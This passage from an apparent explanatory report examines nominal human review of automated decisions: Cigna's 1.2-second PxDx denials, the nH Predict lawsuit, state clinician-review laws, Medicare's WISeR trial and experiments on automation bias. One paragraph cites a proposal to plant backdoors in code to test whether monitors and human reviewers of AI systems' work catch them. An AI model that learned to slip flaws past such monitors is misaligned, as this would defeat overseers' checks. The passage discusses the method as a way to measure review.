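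Under Standard 2, the firm could leave the scores on the screen. It could even try to avoid the act entirely by having the recruiter open the other 450 files, as in California. Under Standard 1, opening those files would help the firm little unless the recruiter decided on each applicant before seeing the score.

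## Health insurers, claim denials and the doctor's signature

An employer that wants to stay outside California's ADMT rules has to work out how quickly a recruiter can read a file and still count as involved. American health insurers have faced a similar question for much longer, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. An insurer subject to such a law must involve a doctor but can keep the review very short.

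### Cigna's PxDx process

In 2023 the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, denied claims. Cigna has a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. Its software checks the codes on a medical bill against this list, a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), and Cigna pays if they match. Former employees said that when the codes didn't match, the software sent the claim to one of Cigna's own doctors, who signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of these doctors said.

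Cigna's internal records show that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take 40 hours at the average pace and about ten years of full-time work at ten minutes each. The recruiter in the hiring example spent two minutes on each file, 100 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on a claim.

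One of the denials concerned Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna wrote that the test was not medically necessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have revealed. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified.

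Cigna (2023) said the coverage misrepresented a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In its fuller account, Cigna says PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It runs only after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not pass the bill to the patient. Cigna also says that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and that its medical directors review the claims that don't match.

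Most of this could be true even if the doctors reviewed nothing. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the software checked about 5 million claims in the two months and automatically paid 4.7 million of them, which nobody objects to. Cigna's statement that doctors review the denials is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.2 seconds each. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that the claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

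### Why a signature pays

Muney explained PxDx by saying that proper reviews cost too much. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process when a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it. Many claims were worth no more than that, so Cigna had simply paid them.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that by adding the test to the PxDx list, it could refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing all those claims would have cost $3.56 million, so Cigna would have lost money by reviewing each claim before refusing it. Cigna added the test to the list, although it acknowledged in its own presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience".

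Wrong denials also cost an insurer little when few people contest them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, an insurer that wrongly denied 100 claims of $350 each would pay five of them, even if every appeal succeeded, and would keep $33,250 of the $35,000 it owed.

Cigna replies that it doesn't profit from denials, because the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the care. But an insurer that holds down its clients' costs will attract and keep them more easily. Muney was certain that PxDx had helped Cigna's own profits.

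Muney has a reasonable point that an insurer shouldn't spend $200 reviewing a $135 claim. It could pay the claim, or it could refuse it automatically, tell the patient that no doctor had looked at it, and make appeals easy. The signature let Cigna refuse claims automatically while presenting each refusal as a doctor's judgment. One former executive told ProPublica that colleagues thought the idea might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

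### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A company can also influence its reviewers through targets, which is the central allegation about nH Predict, a tool built by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The tool compares a patient who needs rehabilitation with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth used it in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older Americans.

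Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, recounts the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Lokken's rehabilitation after about 19 days, and the family paid for nearly a year of further care, until Lokken died. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a class action that began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let an AI tool's predictions override what doctors said their patients needed.

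According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, an employee could give one person five extra days only by ending other people's stays early.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. When the plaintiffs sued, it said the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. It also said its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The company's description of the tool and the reports of a 1% target could both be accurate, because staff may be formally free to depart from a prediction but still follow it for fear of missing the target.

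No court has yet decided whether the plaintiffs are right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. Two contract claims survived, based on plan documents that told members clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information, and the case was still going in late September 2026. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. Cigna is still fighting a suit over PxDx. It asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying it rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

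The lawsuit's figures don't support the 90% error rate that news stories often give for nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 9,980 denials, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. It could still be high, and the low number of appeals isn't evidence that UnitedHealth's other denials were correct.

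### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states have responded with laws that require human oversight instead of using a reliance trigger. These laws require a clinician to be in charge of every denial on medical grounds, or at least forbid insurers to base one on software alone.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan uses to review medical necessity. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool also may not base its output solely on data about a group, which is a problem for any insurer whose tool only compares the patient with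 six million others.

Nebraska's narrower rule, in force since January 2026, bars an AI-based algorithm from being the "sole basis" of a denial. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Texas has barred reviewers since September 2025 from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".

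The table applies these rules to two doctors. One signs denials in batches, as in PxDx. The other reads each file but always ends up agreeing with the software.

| Rule | Signs in batches, files unopened | Reads each file, always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska: AI not the sole basis | Arguably satisfied | Satisfied |
| California: clinician decides after considering the patient's history | Broken | Satisfied |
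| Arizona: individual review and independent judgment | Broken | Satisfied unless someone can prove deference |
| Texas: no automated system makes any part of the denial | Probably broken | Unclear |

A doctor's signature helps an insurer most under Nebraska's rule. The insurer can say that the doctor's approval was a second basis for the denial, and a regulator would have to argue that an approval given in 1.2 seconds is not a basis. Cigna could also argue that the rule doesn't cover PxDx because matching codes is not AI. That argument would fail in California, where the rules cover any software tool. Cigna's point that patients had already received their treatment would not help much there either, since California's review requirements cover decisions made after treatment.

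Texas has the strictest wording, but it is unclear how it applies to the insurer's reviewing doctor. If the software recommended a denial and the doctor agreed after reading the file, the software arguably made part of the decision. An insurer that took this seriously would not show its doctors the software's recommendation until they had reached their own view.

Even before these laws, officials doubted that PxDx was legal. California already required insurers to make a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim, and Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that a review lasting seconds could hardly comply. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet that state's requirements. The new laws make the duty clearer, but regulators still have to find out how doctors review claims.

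State laws also leave out many patients. They generally don't apply when an employer pays its workers' claims itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan, because federal law governs those plans. Medicare Advantage is also mostly governed by federal rules. In 2024 the federal government told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care based on that prediction alone. As in Nebraska, an insurer can meet this standard fairly easily by having a clinician sign off on each decision.

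### Medicare's WISeR model

In traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, doctors have rarely needed approval before treating a patient. This changed in six states in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS wants as many automatic approvals as possible, but a clinician must review every denial, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

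CMS pays WISeR vendors a share of the spending they avert, whereas it reimburses Medicare's usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. The digital-rights group EFF puts the share at up to 20%. At 20%, a vendor could earn $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it.

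CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against this incentive. CMS pays a vendor only once per patient for a given service, and nothing if the doctor gets the denial reversed by resubmitting the request or appealing. It also audits decisions and pays less to vendors with poor scores for accuracy and speed. But a poor score reduces the payment by only 5–10%, according to CMS documents that EFF obtained through a lawsuit, so the vendor would still receive at least $180 of the $200.

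Losing the whole fee is a stronger deterrent, but only if someone contests the denial. Potter cites figures for Medicare Advantage in 2023, when patients and doctors appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR vendor would lose its fee on roughly 10% of its denials. The share could be much higher, because doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. CMS can also remove a vendor from the trial, which would probably cost the vendor far more than any deduction.

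CMS has published much less about what the clinician has to do. At a briefing in July 2025, officials gave no further detail on the nature or extent of the review, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A clinician might meet the requirement either by reading the whole record or by glancing at a summary.

Results from Texas suggest that the reviews there are more than a formality. About 62% of requests are approved on first submission, rising to 84% after review by physicians at the vendor, Cohere Health, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If the software referred the other 38% to the physicians, they approved well over half of those requests, though some approvals may reflect extra documents that the requesting doctors sent in. Either way, Cigna's doctors are unlikely to have found as many reasons to approve claims when they spent 1.2 seconds on each.

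In Washington State, the vendor Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, EFF's documents show. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". By then CMS had also complained to the vendors in Arizona, New Jersey and Ohio, mostly about delays and missing paperwork. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three. The New Jersey vendor took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.

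A patient waiting for an injection goes untreated while a decision is delayed, just as after a denial, but no clinician has to approve the delay. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. They found that patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and use of the other targeted services they studied was almost 20% lower. The gap narrowed after the first three months, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful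 or necessary. Part of the drop may also come from doctors who stopped proposing a treatment because of the paperwork, which left no denial for a clinician to review.

Congress may still end the WISeR trial. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial a month earlier. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

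### Methods of nominal sign-off and the records that expose them

The table lists five ways insurers and other deployers can keep a human reviewer in place while making disagreement unlikely. It includes the case that best illustrates each one.

| Method | Example | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Batch approval | PxDx | The time of each signature and the number of cases signed at once |
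| Targets for agreement | nH Predict, as alleged | Staff scorecards, bonus rules and warnings to staff who missed the target |
| Withholding the file | PxDx | Logs of which documents the reviewer opened, and a copy of the screen the reviewer saw |
| Making disagreement costly | Productivity targets at Cigna, as alleged | The time and steps needed to agree and to disagree, and the performance reviews of staff who often disagreed |
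| Renaming decisions as recommendations | WISeR | Each recommendation beside the final outcome, with the name of anyone who changed it |

Time targets can discourage doctors from disagreeing even if no manager objects. On its dashboards in early 2022, Cigna allowed its doctors about four minutes per request for prior approval, according to a ProPublica article that the campaign group PNHP reposted. Debby Day, who reviewed cases there for 15 years, said that colleagues complained they could not do a good job in that time. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," Day said, according to Newser. Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee and says that its policies do not encourage denials. Cigna's logs of how long each decision took could help settle this. If a denial usually took two minutes and an approval six, a four-minute target would push doctors towards denials even though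 it did not mention them.

The WISeR trial shows why it matters to check whether a "recommendation" is only a recommendation. CMS describes a refusal by a vendor's clinician as a recommendation that Medicare should not cover the treatment. But Medicare's contractor will deny any claim that follows such a refusal, according to GAO, and the patient or doctor then has to appeal. If the contractor always follows the recommendation, the vendor in effect makes the decision. Hanson reports that GAO concluded much the same, finding that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

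Deployers can learn to produce records that look like careful review. A doctor can leave a file open for three minutes without reading it, and software can release signatures one at a time. The Dutch regulator's suggestion of planting false outputs is harder to evade. If an insurer slipped 100 plainly wrong denials into a PxDx batch, a doctor who signs 50 in ten seconds would almost certainly miss them all. Even attentive reviewers would miss some because of automation bias, but catching none would show that the doctor wasn't reviewing the denials.

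Patients can't see any of these records. Van Terheyden received a letter with a doctor's name on it and had no way of knowing how long the doctor had spent on his claim. Reporters obtained the PxDx figures from internal Cigna documents, and EFF had to sue for the WISeR files. A regulator could routinely ask insurers for such figures at little expense. Cigna, for example, was already sending its doctors a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

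## What people do with a machine's recommendation

A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds hasn't reviewed them, but even one who reads every file may defer to the software, perhaps without noticing. A rule that exempts a tool because a competent person checks its output, as California's does, relies on that person to catch the tool's mistakes. Experiments on how people use machine advice give some idea of how often people catch such mistakes.

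### Agreement is not influence

To measure the influence of advice, researchers usually ask for the same judgment twice. In the design that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses, participants make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. If the judgments are numbers, the researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

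Suppose a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 40 percent, then sees the tool's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 55. The officer has moved 15 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted its answer.

Even a small weight on the machine's recommendation can decide a case. If the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 50 and the officer's first estimate is 49, a weight of 0.1 raises the estimate to 50.1, and the bank refuses the loan.

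The formula needs an initial estimate, which few offices record, and it doesn't work when the officer and the tool agree from the start. It also doesn't show whether the officer was right to change the estimate.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how many decisions change after reviewers see the tool's output. Suppose reviewers decide 1,000 cases without seeing the output, and 800 of their decisions match it. They then see the output and decide again, and 950 match. Counting all 950 as the tool's influence would be wrong, because the reviewers had already agreed with it in 800 cases. At least 150 decisions changed, and the number could be as high as 250 if the reviewers switched to the tool's answer in all 200 cases of disagreement and away from it in 50 others. Some of them might have changed their minds just from reading the file again, so a careful study would include a group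 that decides twice without any advice.

The 5% override rate in this example does not by itself show whether the tool changed hundreds of decisions or none.

### Two experiments on hiring

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory tool. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), they recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

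About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the people who got advice which kind of AI it came from.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

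The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. Those using the fair AI did not, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. A tool that has only a weak influence on each choice can therefore harm a group by pushing in the same direction every time. A decisive-factor test would probably not cover such a tool.

In the other experiment, people followed the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people in the United States to pick three of five applicants for interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men had equally good résumés, and the fifth applicant was an unqualified distractor. Participants had four minutes to read everything. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias.

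The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager. Because participants picked three people, anyone who avoided the distractor had to favour one group.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants favoured white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
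| Severely biased towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only slightly. When the AI was severely biased against white applicants, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour those applicants.

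These results probably overstate how closely a real recruiter would follow a tool. The applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie, and the researchers paid everyone the same whatever they chose. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring. But real recruiters often have to choose between similar applicants, and a biased tool can do a lot of damage in those cases. The recruiter in the hiring example spends two minutes on each file, about twice as long as participants had for each qualified résumé.

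*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Its experiment suggests that this review does little to remove bias when the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation beside each applicant's file. Every applicant the AI recommends is qualified, so no single choice looks wrong, and the bias appears only in the totals, which an individual reviewer may never see.

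### Experts make the same mistakes, less often

Training seems to help people resist incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at a rate of 3.9%. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets' training doesn't appear to have made them more willing to accept correct advice.

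In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, a net increase of nine errors.

The study found automation bias in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. The 560 include every case in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate must have been higher among the cases where it was wrong. Because studies of automation bias often differ in what they count, a 7% rate in one may reflect more deference than a 9% rate in another.

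Experience doesn't remove the problem either. In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, both novice and experienced radiologists were significantly less accurate.

Advice can also make people less willing to admit they are unsure. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI advice declined to answer about 35% of the time. With advice, the rate was 1%, or 7% when participants were paid for accuracy. This matters for reviewers because "I don't know" is often the right response to a file with too little information, and it should lead someone to ask for more documents.

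The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. An employer could therefore make recruiters defer to the ranking more just by requiring them to write a paragraph whenever they depart from it, but not when they follow it.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists largely of such experiments and conceptual papers, and is therefore disconnected from how people oversee AI at work.

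### Override rates in prisons, employment offices and courts

One of the best-known override rates comes from RisCanvi, software that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate risks such as reoffending. El País (2021) reported that about 800 psychologists, lawyers, criminologists, educators and social workers regularly used it in 2021. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure from that year showing that staff disagreed with the software's assessment only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend.

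These two figures together don't prove that staff deferred to a bad tool. If 5% of the other prisoners reoffend, for example, then the high-risk prisoners, at 18%, are more than three times as likely to do so, and staff may have no way of telling which ones will. The 18% figure matters if officials take "high risk" to mean that a prisoner will probably reoffend, because they would be wrong roughly four times out of five. Agudo and colleagues say that the system doesn't show officials the figure.

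The procedure also discouraged disagreement, because a second person had to approve any change an official made to RisCanvi's assessment. Fear of punishment had a similar effect at the Polish employment offices, whose software sorted unemployed people into categories. Martínez Cristóbal, who studied RisCanvi and a Spanish police tool, attributes officials' deference to both automation bias and pressure to be cautious. An official who overrules a high-risk rating will be blamed if the prisoner reoffends, whereas one who follows the rating can cite the software to justify the decision.

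An override rate also leaves out people whom the tool never assessed. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). The 3.2% figure may also be out of date. Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) proposed changes to the algorithm, and in February 2025 the Catalan government planned to update it that year.

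American judges disagree with their tools much more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges in one study followed the recommendations of the PSA, a tool for pretrial release decisions, 70% of the time. Measuring the tool's influence would also require knowing how often judges who hadn't seen the recommendation made the same decision. The review cites several other studies with high override rates, and one in which some judges outperformed the algorithm.

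Override rates can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from Kentucky, where judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A tool could therefore meet a reliance trigger in its first year but not in its third, even if neither the software nor the law had changed.

### Telling deference from accuracy

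A low override rate may mean that reviewers defer to the tool or that the tool is usually right. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the tool in 30 of them, a rate of 3%. In the first office, the tool makes 30 mistakes and the reviewers correct them all. In the second, it makes 200 mistakes, and the reviewers correct 30 and approve the other 170.

An auditor could tell the two offices apart by checking 100 randomly chosen outputs that the reviewers accepted. The auditor would find no mistakes in the first office and about 18 in the second. Checking only the overrides would not help, because all 30 in each office were justified.

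The difficulty is identifying mistakes. A lender can see whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. A prison cannot observe whether someone it kept inside would have reoffended if released. In such cases the auditor needs other experts to decide a sample of cases without seeing the tool's output. These experts will make mistakes too, but the tool will not have influenced them.

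*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends that organisations examine the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. Few of these records exist unless an organisation decides in advance to keep them. A law that exempts companies for using human review could make keeping these records a condition of the exemption.

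### Green's case against oversight policies

A law that requires a person to review a tool's recommendations may not help, and may do harm, if reviewers often miss the tool's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, 20 of which restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Green concludes that most research contradicts the policies' central assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms.

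The policies then do harm by letting an agency adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to reject as too inaccurate or unfair, because a person will supposedly catch the errors. When the tool gets a case wrong, the vendor can say that the tool only gave advice, and the agency can say that its employee made the final decision. The blame falls on a caseworker who didn't choose the tool and may have had little chance of spotting the error.

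Green would require agencies to explain in writing, before using an algorithm, why it suits the decision, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Agencies would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green argues that agencies should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human in charge.

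The EDPS similarly concludes that a decision is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This contradicts a common assumption, close to the idea behind many reliance triggers, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system. The EDPS gives the example of Durham's police force in England, which began using software in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the software.

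Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is acting on its own and to arrange oversight accordingly. The EDPS says this isn't a legal interpretation. If a legislator adopted the presumption, it would work somewhat like the one in Colorado's draft rules.

The EDPS also rejects the assumption that operators have the authority to decide. In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EDPS adds that organisations cannot assume a system will hand unusual cases to a person, since it may not detect them.

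Another assumption on the list is that people and machines work better together than either does alone. *Man and machine* describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. A court might adopt the tool on that evidence to improve its judges' predictions, but the people in this experiment weren't an effective check on the algorithm.

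This is also a difficulty for Green's proposal. If an agency can't show that its reviewers catch errors, it must do without the tool, and its staff may make even more mistakes on their own. Green would reply that the agency should also have to prove that its staff do worse without the tool, and that accuracy isn't the only aim. A person who loses a benefit may want someone to consider circumstances that no algorithm has data on.

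### Giving the reviewer a defined job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price share much of Green's scepticism about adding a person to an automated decision. The EDPS quotes their warning that hybrid systems can "all too easily foster the worst of both worlds", for example when slow people hold up a fast algorithm and their biases make it less consistent. But they propose defining the person's role as part of regulating the person and machine as one system.

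What a reviewer needs depends on the reviewer's role. A reviewer who checks credit scores for errors needs the applicant's bank statements, enough time, and some idea of where the score tends to be wrong. A reviewer who hears complaints needs the power to reopen a case, but doesn't have to check every score. An auditor could judge the first reviewer by the share of errors caught, and the second by how often new facts from an applicant changed the result. California's definition of human involvement covers the reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority but doesn't mention a purpose, so there is no obvious way to tell whether the reviewer has succeeded.

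The two proposals fit together fairly well. An organisation needs to know what a reviewer is supposed to achieve before it can test whether the reviewer works, and defining the role achieves little unless someone checks that people can perform it. Green's requirement of public approval is designed for government agencies and would be hard to apply to every employer that buys hiring software. A lighter version could require an employer that claims a human-involvement exemption to test its reviewers first and give the results to the regulator on request. Employers would then find it harder to exempt themselves with only a job description as evidence.

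### Judging before seeing the output

The most studied safeguard is to make reviewers decide before they see the tool's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other "cognitive forcing" methods, which are meant to make people think before accepting advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who judged first made better decisions than those who saw its answer first, although they still relied on it too much. The methods were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

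Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong about one of them. Some saw the AI's assessment first, while others gave their own judgment first. In the case the AI got wrong, 66% of those who judged first answered correctly, compared with 37% of those who saw its assessment first.

But the people who judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment, and many changed their minds. Of the 74 people in this group, 49 had the right answer before they saw it and only 32 afterwards. Ten ended up with the AI's answer, and the remaining 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure instead of persuading them. The group's final accuracy of 43% was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's assessment first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also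 found no significant difference in the final decisions.

Having the reviewer judge first is therefore weak protection if they can revise the decision after seeing the AI's output. Protection would be stronger if the first judgment stood unless someone else reviewed the disagreement. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an independent person or committee settles any conflict. The extra review adds expense only when the person and the AI disagree.

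Whether or not it improves decisions, the method also produces the initial judgments that an auditor needs to measure a tool's influence. Colorado's draft rules would probably accept these judgments as evidence of independence.

### Planted errors, caseloads and the wording of advice

Planting errors is a more direct way to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies whose staff review the work of AI systems. A company would insert flaws, such as a backdoor in code, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

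Planting ten obvious errors in a machine's recommendations can be enough to show that a reviewer is approving them without checking. A reviewer who usually catches half of such errors would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests. A reviewer who catches all ten may still miss real errors, which can be subtler. For example, no reviewer would notice from a single file that a tool marks down applicants who wear headscarves.

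There is much less evidence that planted errors make reviewers more careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong, which seems sensible. The proposal in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is meant to measure review and has not been proven to improve it.

Some evidence supports caseload limits, though most of it is indirect. Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so some minimum time is necessary. Beyond that minimum, extra time may not make people defer much less. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure. Caseload limits might therefore reduce the damage from wrong advice without making people follow it less often.

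Changing how the tool presents its output may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to Black and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. This somewhat supports Colorado's decision to treat summaries more leniently than recommendations, although a flag such as "potential fraudster" may influence people as strongly as a recommendation.

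Warnings have a smaller effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified images by the proportion of dark and light cells. On images that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice made errors 32% of the time if the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong, and 35% if not. People without the AI made errors 4% of the time. The warning helped more in the second phase, when the error rates were 15% with it and 24% without. Wilson and colleagues had some people take a test of unconscious bias before the hiring task and others after it. None of the paper's direct comparisons between these groups was statistically significant, although the university reported that bias dropped by 13% when people took the test first.

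The firm in the hiring example could try some of these methods with little effort. It could hide the scores on a random 25 of the 50 files and see whether the recruiter's choices followed the ranking less closely. It could also add five invented applicants who have high scores but lack an essential qualification. Their files would take the recruiter ten minutes to read, and a recruiter who invited several of them would be following the scores.

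Suppose the firm ran the same test among the 450 applicants whom the tool ranked too low for the recruiter to see, and planted five excellent applicants there. The recruiter would miss all five, however careful or well trained, because nobody opens those files.

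## The EU AI Act, which uses both kinds of trigger

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The Act puts most of the duties for a hiring tool on its developer (the "provider"), who must meet them before selling it.

### A list of uses, an exemption and a compute threshold

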